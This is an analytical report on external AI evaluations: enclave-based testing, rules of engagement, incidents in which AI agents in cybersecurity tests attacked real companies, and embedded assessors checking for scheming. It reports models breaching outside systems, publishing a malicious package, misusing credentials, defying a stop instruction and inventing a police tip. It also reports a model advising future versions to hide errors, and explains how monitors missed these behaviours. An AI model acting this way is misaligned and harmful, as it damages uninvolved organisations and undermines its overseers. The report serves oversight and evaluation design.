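In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind on a private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to test for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

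OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. AVERI decrypted the model's responses and had its staff judge them, rather than receiving only a score. This makes sense for safety prompts, since people often have to read an answer to decide whether it is harmful.

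The claim that Google couldn't see the prompts is somewhat too strong, because the technical report describes three weaknesses. Rewriting all of Google's software with open components would have been too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect some of the code that ran inside the enclave. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that they got the same hash. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

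The third weakness matters because Google also owned the cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer collude. That assurance is weaker when the cloud company has an interest in the test, and here AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google. Nothing suggests that Google looked at them, and doing so would have been much harder than reading an ordinary server log. Still, AVERI depended partly on Google's honesty. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by asking for a cloud that belongs to neither side, with an attestation service that the developer doesn't run.

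The developer took little risk in this trial because Gemini's weights stayed on Google's own cloud. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether Google would send them to an enclave on someone else's machines. The model also ran on a single H100. The technical report gives no scores or running times, so readers can't judge whether testing inside the enclave changed the results.

### Progress towards larger models

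In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the technique needed to become significantly more efficient before it could work for frontier models. The hardware has improved, and NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can protect a model spread across up to eight processors, with encrypted links between them, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal speed, but this is its best figure, and workloads made up of many small operations slow down more.

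Speed on one machine therefore no longer looks like the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than the hardware does. The largest models may need several machines with protected connections between them, which Trask and colleagues describe as the next step.

Other industries have started to rely on the same kind of protection. Google Cloud (2026) describes a platform that it built with Apple for Apple's private AI service. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that MedPerf, a system for testing medical AI on patient records, began running in August 2026 in a protected environment that hides the records and the model's code. MedPerf is the closer comparison because both the hospital and the developer have information to protect. NIST plans to use OpenMined's software in evaluations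 and to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

### What can still leak

The approved result can carry secrets out of an enclave. A dishonest evaluator could write a program that hides information about the model in its output, and the developer might miss this when inspecting the code. The size of the output limits how much she could smuggle out of the 200-question test:

| What leaves the enclave | The most information it can carry |
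|---|---|
| Number of right answers | 8 bits, or one byte |
| Totals for right, wrong and refused | About 14 bits |
| Right, wrong or refused for each question | About 40 bytes |
| Full answers of 500 words each | About 600,000 bytes |

A total is too small to contain a useful part of a model's weights. Full answers are also tiny compared with a terabyte of weights, but they could easily contain a system prompt or some secret code. They could also reveal the evaluator's secrets, because someone who reads 500 words on how to grow a particular virus can guess the question. If full answers have to leave the enclave, only the evaluator should receive them, as in AVERI's test.

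Hardware flaws are harder to judge. OpenMined acknowledges in its account of the 2024 trial that earlier secure chips had several kinds of weakness, including side channels, through which an attacker learns secrets from clues such as timing. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine enclave, and both sides would send it their secrets. The lowest layers of a chip's software are closed source, so both sides have to trust Intel or AMD for that code. The two sides can at least refuse any chip whose software is older than an agreed version, and check for newly published attacks shortly before the test.

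Attestation also can't prove that customers will get the model tested in the enclave. A developer could submit a well-behaved version and sell another. Beers and Toner mention a check against such swaps as a possible future feature. For now, the program can release a hash of the weights and the developer can state that its public service uses a file with the same hash, but the evaluator has to trust that statement.

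### Fixed tests and open questions

Enclaves suit fixed tests because both sides can approve the whole program in advance. In an open investigation, investigators choose each question based on the last answer. If METR and Redwood had needed 28 minutes of joint approval for each of 50 follow-up searches in the Hugging Face records, the approvals would have taken about 23 hours. They also could not have learned from an enclave that PHASEONE was an agent. Investigators who need to read widely and question staff are better off working in a remote environment or at the developer's offices.

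Some tests of a model's internals could run inside an enclave. Tlaie and Farrell use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on a model without copying its parameters. An enclave could offer a narrower version of this access. For example, an approved program could check the model's activations for signs that the model recognises a test, then release only how often those signs appeared.

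Agents are harder to test this way. An enclave has to restrict outgoing messages, so an agent that needs websites or other services would have to use simulated ones inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make such tests safer, because an agent that altered its harness would change the hash and immediately stop the test. But NVIDIA writes that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so this would work only if repeated checks were added.

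For most tests, zero data retention and a held-back half are probably enough. An enclave seems worth the extra work when the questions are classified or very expensive to replace. But an enclave can't make a developer agree to the test. Beers and Toner note that in every use of OpenMined's system up to early 2025, the model's owner could refuse any question. They suggest that legislation could require companies to allow important research.

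## Keeping tests inside the agreed limits

An enclave isolates a test from the outside world, but most tests of AI agents run on ordinary networks, where a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part. In capture-the-flag, a common cybersecurity test, an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The evaluator lets the agent choose its method in order to see what it can do. If the test machines have internet access by mistake, the agent may attack a real company.

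Human testers can make the same mistake, but they are more likely to notice that a target is real, and they can call someone to ask. An agent may do hundreds or thousands of runs that nobody watches live, and these runs usually lack the filters that would block an attack by the released product.

The risk grows when the developer and the evaluator each run part of the test. Suppose the evaluator builds the network, and the developer supplies the model and writes its prompt. The developer tells the agent that it has no internet access, but the evaluator has left a connection open. Neither side would notice the mismatch by checking only its own part. Someone has to compare the prompt with the network, and unless the agreement names that person, each side may assume the other has done it.

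### Rules of engagement

Companies that break into their clients' systems to test them use a document called the rules of engagement, which sets the limits of the test. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), also known as SP 800-115, includes a template. Once both sides have signed, the testers may do what the document lists without asking again. The main terms also work for AI agents, with some changes:

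| Term | In an ordinary security test | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised targets | The systems that testers may attack, and those they must leave alone | The agent needs the list in its prompt, because it hasn't read the contract |
| Network limits | The addresses that testers work from and may reach | A firewall should enforce the limits in case the agent ignores or misreads them |
| Hours | The days and times of testing | Runs can last longer than a working day, so somebody has to be on call or the runs have to pause |
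| Emergency contacts | People on each side who will answer the phone | At least one of them must be able to cut off the model |
| Stopping conditions | Events that end the test, such as damage to a live system | Software has to detect most of them |
| Owners' permission | Written consent from everyone who owns a target, which may include a hosting company | Somebody also has to check that the fictional targets don't share names with real ones |

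Testers can easily end up without the owner's permission even when everyone acts in good faith. In September 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the company Coalfire to test security at several courthouses. Two of its employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse at night, set off the alarm and waited for the police. They showed the deputies a letter of authorisation from the state. But the county owned the building, and the sheriff decided that the state had no right to authorise a break-in there. He arrested both men for burglary, and they spent the night in jail.

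State officials said they hadn't intended the contract to allow forced entry after hours, but Coalfire thought it did. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. Six years later the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000 to settle their lawsuit.

The state could have prevented most of this by getting a signature from the county. Warning the sheriff would have spoiled a test of how his deputies respond, but one senior county official could have approved the test and kept it secret. A client, including an AI developer that hires an evaluator, can only give permission for what it owns.

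### Anthropic's three incidents, then a fourth

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during capture-the-flag tests in environments built by Irregular. In the prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and states that neither knew about the open connection.

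In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach its intended one and broke into one company's application.

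Several ordinary checks could have prevented these incidents. Nobody had tested every route to the internet before the runs began, and nobody was watching the logs live. The prompts didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. Irregular could also have looked up the name of its fictional company before using it.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It had found the three incidents by 24 July, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the victims. It had trouble reaching one of them. The other two had not noticed the break-ins, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

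The search covered 141,006 runs, of which six were involved in the incidents. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find this kind of failure. An automatic alert for any connection to an outside address could have caught all six as they happened.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. An early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January, also in an environment that the same partner had built. The AI agents that ran the first full search had missed the incident because they overlooked a whole set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. METR's request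 for data led to the discovery before METR had begun its review, which suggests that developers should assemble complete records even when no outsider has asked for them.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' reasoning described the real systems as part of the exercise. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had originally stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

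Anthropic still thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, which seems right. The reruns mean evaluators shouldn't count on an agent to notice the mistake and stop. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information.

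### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given the model, Muse Spark, internet access. The model then exploited a security weakness at another company. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

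It isn't clear who noticed the breach, or when the victim found out. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement very brief and vague. The statement doesn't show whether Meta had checked the environment itself or relied entirely on Irregular.

Google's case became public only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. On 18 September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test run by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one of the victims had the same name as the fictional target, as in Anthropic's case. Gemini reached the other two with login details it found in public online repositories.

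Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases after recognising that the companies were real. It doesn't regard the behaviour as misalignment, and it saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that the company had made sure the three victims knew, but she didn't say when.

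Stopping was clearly better than continuing, but I wouldn't conclude much from three cases. Anthropic had made a similar point about its research model in July, before the reruns. Google could test its claim in the same way, by rerunning Gemini from just before it stopped.

Google's reason for keeping quiet is also weak, because one company's disclosure can lead others to find break-ins that neither they nor their victims have noticed. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, around the time Anthropic contacted it.

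### Whose mistake it was

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the environment | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| What each side believed | Both thought the machines were offline, according to Anthropic | Meta calls the access inadvertent | Irregular says the access was unintended |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, in July and August | Unclear | Unclear, but Irregular alerted developers in late July |
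| When the victims were told | From 27 July | Unclear | Before 18 September, exact date unclear |
| What is disputed or uncertain | How far the models' own misbehaviour was to blame | Whether the model changed the victim's systems | Whether Google should have announced the incidents |

Meta blames Irregular alone, whereas Anthropic refers to both a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration, and says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stresses that the models did not escape from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or do anything sophisticated, and that it has no "current open issues". The claim that no model escaped is consistent with the developers' accounts, because a model can use a connection that is already open without escaping.

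A misunderstanding and a misconfiguration need different remedies. If Irregular thought Anthropic wanted internet access, a written list of network limits would have exposed the disagreement. If both wanted the machines offline and someone set them up wrongly, only a test of the connection would have helped. Both checks take little effort, so it makes sense to do both.

When developers share an evaluator, its mistakes can also affect several of them. According to Hindustan Times, the evaluator Irregular was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. A developer can ask its evaluator to promise to report any containment failure within a day, including one during another client's test. The evaluator doesn't have to name the other client.

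### When internet access is deliberate

Keeping every test offline would prevent most accidents of this kind, but some tests need the internet. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so an agent tested offline may seem less dangerous than it is.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in 122 test runs. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (about 8%) and found no harm to anyone outside the test. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions with its cyber safeguards off, but did not escape its sandbox.

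With 122 runs, the true rate of unsanctioned actions could plausibly be between about 5% and 14%, if the runs were independent. If the rate is 8%, an evaluator who does 50 such runs has less than a 2% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. She should expect her stopping conditions to apply and have somebody ready to act.

The institute's 8% isn't comparable with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, which are much more serious than most unsanctioned actions. Its 141,006 runs also included every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and in many of those the model probably never went online.

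Clear instructions don't fully solve the problem either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further cases, some on US government websites. The cases had minimal real-world impact. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form although its instructions were to stop before submitting. In another, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which the police's system treated as spam. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

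### What Anthropic changed before resuming

Anthropic resumed its internal cybersecurity evaluations first, and by 31 August it had also resumed external ones for unreleased models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

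For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes.

It then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

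- **Isolation.** By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection goes to the model's API. The evaluator keeps the API keys outside the sandbox and verifies the setup before every evaluation.
- **An attempted escape.** Before the real test, the evaluator has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model must stop and report if it succeeds.
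- **Solvable tasks.** The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible.
- **Explicit limits.** The prompt lists permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and phrases them as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access".
- **Live monitoring.** Software that knows the limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model crosses a limit, the software alerts a person and ends the run.

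If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic first works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its limits.

The wording of the limits matters. An agent that is told it is offline and then reaches a website can conclude that the website must be fake. Anthropic's research model did roughly this, and decided that it was using a copy of the entire internet. An instruction not to go online still applies if the connection turns out to be real. The Haiku case shows that a model may ignore such an instruction, so the evaluator still needs a firewall.

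Monitoring that relies on the model's reasoning is the most doubtful part. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the chain of thought after a run, and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about. For an offline test, a rule that ends the run at the first connection to an unapproved address is probably more dependable, because nothing in the transcript can change it.

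Anthropic's list omits two safeguards that evaluators can add in an afternoon. The first is checking fictional names against real ones, since shared names contributed to break-ins by both Claude and Gemini. The second is a way for the agent to give up. In the fourth incident, Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

### A checklist before the test

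The checklist below assumes that the evaluator builds the environment, while the developer supplies the model and writes the prompt. If they divide the work differently, they should reassign the checks, but each check should still belong to one party. That party sends the evidence to the other before the first run.

| Check | Responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List the permitted targets, actions, network addresses and hours | Evaluator | List signed by both sides |
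| Get permission from the owner of every real system on the list | Evaluator | Signed letters |
| Search for real companies, websites and software with the same names as fictional ones | Evaluator | Dated search results |
| Try to reach several unapproved addresses from every test machine | Evaluator | Log of failed connections |
| Have the model try to escape under supervision, and repair any weakness | Evaluator | Transcript and list of repairs |
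| Solve each task once with a known solution | Evaluator | Record of the solution |
| Give the agent a command that ends its run, and try it | Evaluator | Log of a stopped run |
| List the safeguards that are switched off | Developer | Dated statement |
| Compare the prompt with the target list and the connection log, and write its limits as instructions | Developer | Approved prompt |
| Trigger a harmless violation to see whether the monitor ends the run and alerts someone | Evaluator | Time from violation to stop |
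| Name a person who can cut off the model whenever runs are active, and phone that person outside office hours | Developer | Name, deputy and time of the test call |
| Prepare to notify any outside victim within 24 hours of discovery | Developer | Draft notice and name of the sender |
| Approve the start, and repeat the affected checks after any change to the model, prompt or network | Developer | Signed approval for each version |

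## Judging whether an arrangement is good enough

Readers outside the company have to judge an engagement from an announcement and, some months later, a report. They can't see whether anyone worked through a checklist like this one.

### The pledges of September 2026

Much of the argument over embedded evaluators concerns whether companies are keeping promises they made in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding external evaluators in AI companies as a first step towards controlling the pace of development. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic compared the access to an employee's. Evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI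 would do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio, he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

That phrase is vague, because a company's accountants and its senior safety researchers are all employees but can't open the same files. The AI Evaluator Forum proposes a more precise standard, that evaluators get the same access as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. Similarly, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Under either standard, readers can ask whether the developer's own risk researchers could open anything the evaluator couldn't.

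### Three sets of criteria

The AI Evaluator Forum, OpenAI and Apollo each published criteria for work by outside evaluators between 18 and 30 September. The Forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, according to NPR. Its letter sets five minimum conditions: independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has a narrower focus, the risk of losing control over models that scheme. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo regards its principles as a minimal starting point.

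OpenAI's document, by Lama Ahmad, also relies on claims. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity. For example, a developer might argue that it can safely use a new model internally because training didn't reward deception and a monitor would catch any attempt to switch off the logs. If an evaluator shows that the monitor misses such attempts, the argument fails.

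OpenAI wants outsiders to examine four areas. Constantin describes the first two, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists all four:

- safety cases for training, internal use and public release
- the most important safeguards, including whether they survive attempts to get around them
- dangerous capabilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement
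- serious incidents of misalignment

The three organisations want broadly similar things, but they differ on how much the developer may control.

| | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or governance by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no reward that depends on the findings | Follows the practice of independent auditing in other high-stakes industries | Competent, independent assessors, with several working in parallel |
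| Access | The same systems, data, tools and offices as senior risk staff, plus private talks with employees | Equivalent to an employee's | In proportion to the assessment, within legal, security and intellectual property limits |
| Disclosure | Methods, findings, evidence and terms, with time-limited redactions on a few grounds | Public reports on whether the developer's claims hold | Transparent methods, time for the developer to fix problems before publication, redactions on request |
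| Weight in decisions | Direct contact with the company's board | Findings must influence decisions about developing new models | Assessors check whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case |

The Forum's terms give evaluators access to everything a senior risk researcher can see, except data that belongs to customers and other outsiders, while OpenAI's give them only what they need to answer the question being studied. Suppose an evaluator is studying whether one training run rewarded deception, and finds that the model was already deceptive when the run began. She can open the records of the earlier run under the Forum's terms, but under OpenAI's she probably has to negotiate a wider scope first, which may take longer than she has.

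The Forum's rule on independence is much stricter than a general promise to choose independent people, but it doesn't settle who chooses them. According to Reuters, experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers. The Forum partly addresses this by asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that doesn't depend on favourable findings. It also wants companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff, so if a developer chose one sympathetic evaluator, the others could still point that out.

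Whether publication should wait for a fix depends on the finding. Giving a developer time to repair a security hole before publication makes sense. But suppose an evaluator finds that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Attackers could not exploit that finding, and training a replacement might take months, so waiting for a fix would mainly protect the company's reputation.

The criteria are weakest on what happens after the evaluators finish. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little effect on decisions. The Forum gives evaluators a way to reach the board, but a board can read a report and do nothing. Constantin's account of OpenAI's document mentions no finding that would oblige the company to stop training or delay a release. OpenAI could therefore satisfy nearly all of the criteria and still continue training or release a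 model on schedule after a damning report.

Safety cases offer a fairly simple remedy. If the developer publishes the claims its decision depends on, and an evaluator refutes one, readers can ask for a new argument. The developer could also commit in advance to suspend the activity until it has that argument.

Each organisation's criteria suit its own interests. Evaluators benefit from more access and safer funding, while OpenAI has secrets to protect and products to release. These interests don't invalidate the criteria, but they make it useful to look at the terms evaluators accept when they negotiate. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and on 29 September Apollo Research argued that meaningful testing requires employee-equivalent access. In November, Transluce and Apollo both accepted much narrower terms.

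### Why access isn't enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the access that companies have promised produces useful results. An evaluator can have permission to open every file and still learn very little. To get evidence from that access, she has to find the relevant records, recognise the problem, and rule out innocent explanations.

Suppose six evaluators can open all 10 million transcripts from a training run. They search the transcripts with an AI model, which flags 0.1%, or 10,000, as suspicious. If each person can check 20 a day, the team needs 83 working days (about four months) to read all the flagged transcripts. If the search misses half of the real cases, the evaluators won't find those however long they stay. A report that mentions only access to 10 million transcripts would make this work sound far more thorough than it is.

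Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a related criticism of METR's work at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, because they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of internal documents. He presents no evidence about METR in particular, but his point about numbers holds if the aim is to assess the whole company, though six people can do much more with one well-chosen question.

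Even a sound result may not apply outside the setting where evaluators obtained it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that results at one level of scope may not carry over to another. They cite a randomised trial by METR in which software developers unexpectedly took longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools. Similarly, a monitor that catches sabotage in a test environment may fail in a company where staff ignore its alerts. To make a claim about the company, evaluators also have to look at what staff do with the alerts.

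Chen and colleagues also note that the tools evaluators use to inspect agents' transcripts need to be evaluated too. One inexpensive method is to hide 50 known cases of misbehaviour among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it finds 45, readers have some reason to believe a report that it found nothing else, at least for similar misbehaviour.

### Levels of assurance

In their January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them.

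The scale helps because engagements with similar access can rely to very different degrees on the developer's honesty. Readers can ask whether the evaluator would have noticed if the developer had left out a thousand incriminating transcripts. If not, the conclusion depends on trust in the developer, and the audit belongs near the bottom of the scale. The Hugging Face investigators noticed that most of the attack was missing because they traced random messages back to whoever wrote them. This check made their investigation stronger, but it was still far from AAL-4 because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

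A low level of assurance can be adequate when a developer wants help finding bugs, because it has little reason to deceive the person looking for them. Someone deciding whether a company may safely run a very capable model should want more assurance, because the company may profit from a favourable answer.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside AI models). The first assessments cover models during training and internal use.

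| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, related training and test records, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR, first assessment | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
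| METR, second assessment | Whether OpenAI's own systems recognise such behaviour | Scope still under discussion in November |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems |

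Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. This may turn out to be the most important of the assessments, because even a perfect test is of little use if OpenAI has already fixed the release date.

Apollo's agreement is the easiest to judge, because it names specific claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 1 October 2026) defines subversion as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. It lists four claims that Apollo thinks every developer must be able to make. Mowshowitz quotes the version in OpenAI's announcement, which differs in two places.

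| Apollo in October | OpenAI in November |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | The same |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion |
| Models never attempted subversion during internal use | The same |
| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable |

OpenAI's versions of the second and fourth claims are easier to satisfy, though it may not have intended any difference. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, the claim that the tests don't elicit subversion is true, but the model may still be prone to it. Reasoning that is detectable can also go undetected. For example, a monitor that covers only half of OpenAI's agents would miss many attempts it could have recognised. Apollo's reports will be more useful if they address the October versions.

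The verdict could be unfavourable. UA.News writes that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This looks close to what Apollo means by subversion, so the outcome may depend on whether Apollo is allowed to examine GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo's six people will have four months. They can see code and datasets relevant to subversion, as well as the results of reinforcement learning, including the rewards and any available reasoning. They can also query intermediate checkpoints. This access is well suited to testing the first claim. For example, if the records show that a model scored higher when it evaded a monitor, Apollo will have direct evidence that training rewarded subversion.

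The access is less suitable for the third claim because it covers only agreed models and periods. Even if Apollo found no attempts in those records, it could not conclude that OpenAI's models never made any. Readers should check whether Apollo reports that there were no attempts at all or only that it found none in the records it saw.

OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. Infeasibility is probably the hardest of these grounds for an outsider to assess, since it may mean that something can't be done or only that it would take engineers a week. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI first thought a fuller set of transcripts would take too long to collect, then supplied it within two weeks. An evaluator who is told that a request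 is infeasible should ask how many days of work it would take and publish the answer.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics argue that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can often approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to, and that it gives each assessor different terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening and approves of the partners, but he concludes the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge of 12 September. To him this looks like a retreat from a stronger promise to a weaker one, although he hopes the pilot will lead to more.

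OpenAI defends this arrangement as only a first phase. According to ITPro, the company says that assessors get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs, and that further embedded engagements will follow. No standards yet exist for this work, so trying several arrangements before giving evaluators access to everything seems reasonable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

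Evaluators can find serious problems in narrow engagements too, without needing access to the whole company's messages. CNA reports that the two researchers from METR and Redwood who tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer also found a possible way for agents in Codex to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

The critics are right about the pledge. An OpenAI safety researcher can presumably discuss confidential work with a colleague without first checking whether that person is on a list. But the gap is larger for some assessors than for others. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, so the main restriction is the choice of run. Apollo has suitable access for only some of its claims. Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board if OpenAI refuses a request.

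Goodfire fits the description of an independent assessor least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests that it values its independence, but a company that might still sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire's work could well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as outside confirmation that they are safe.

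Apollo's and OpenAI's research chiefs were publicly disputing the pilot's scope by early December, so the terms may still change. OpenAI also faces pressure from outside the agreements. California sued it in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but a court can also order a company to produce documents that it would never give an invited evaluator.

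### What Anthropic has put in place

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes much closer to the September pledges. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is almost the opposite of how OpenAI's approved list for Apollo works.

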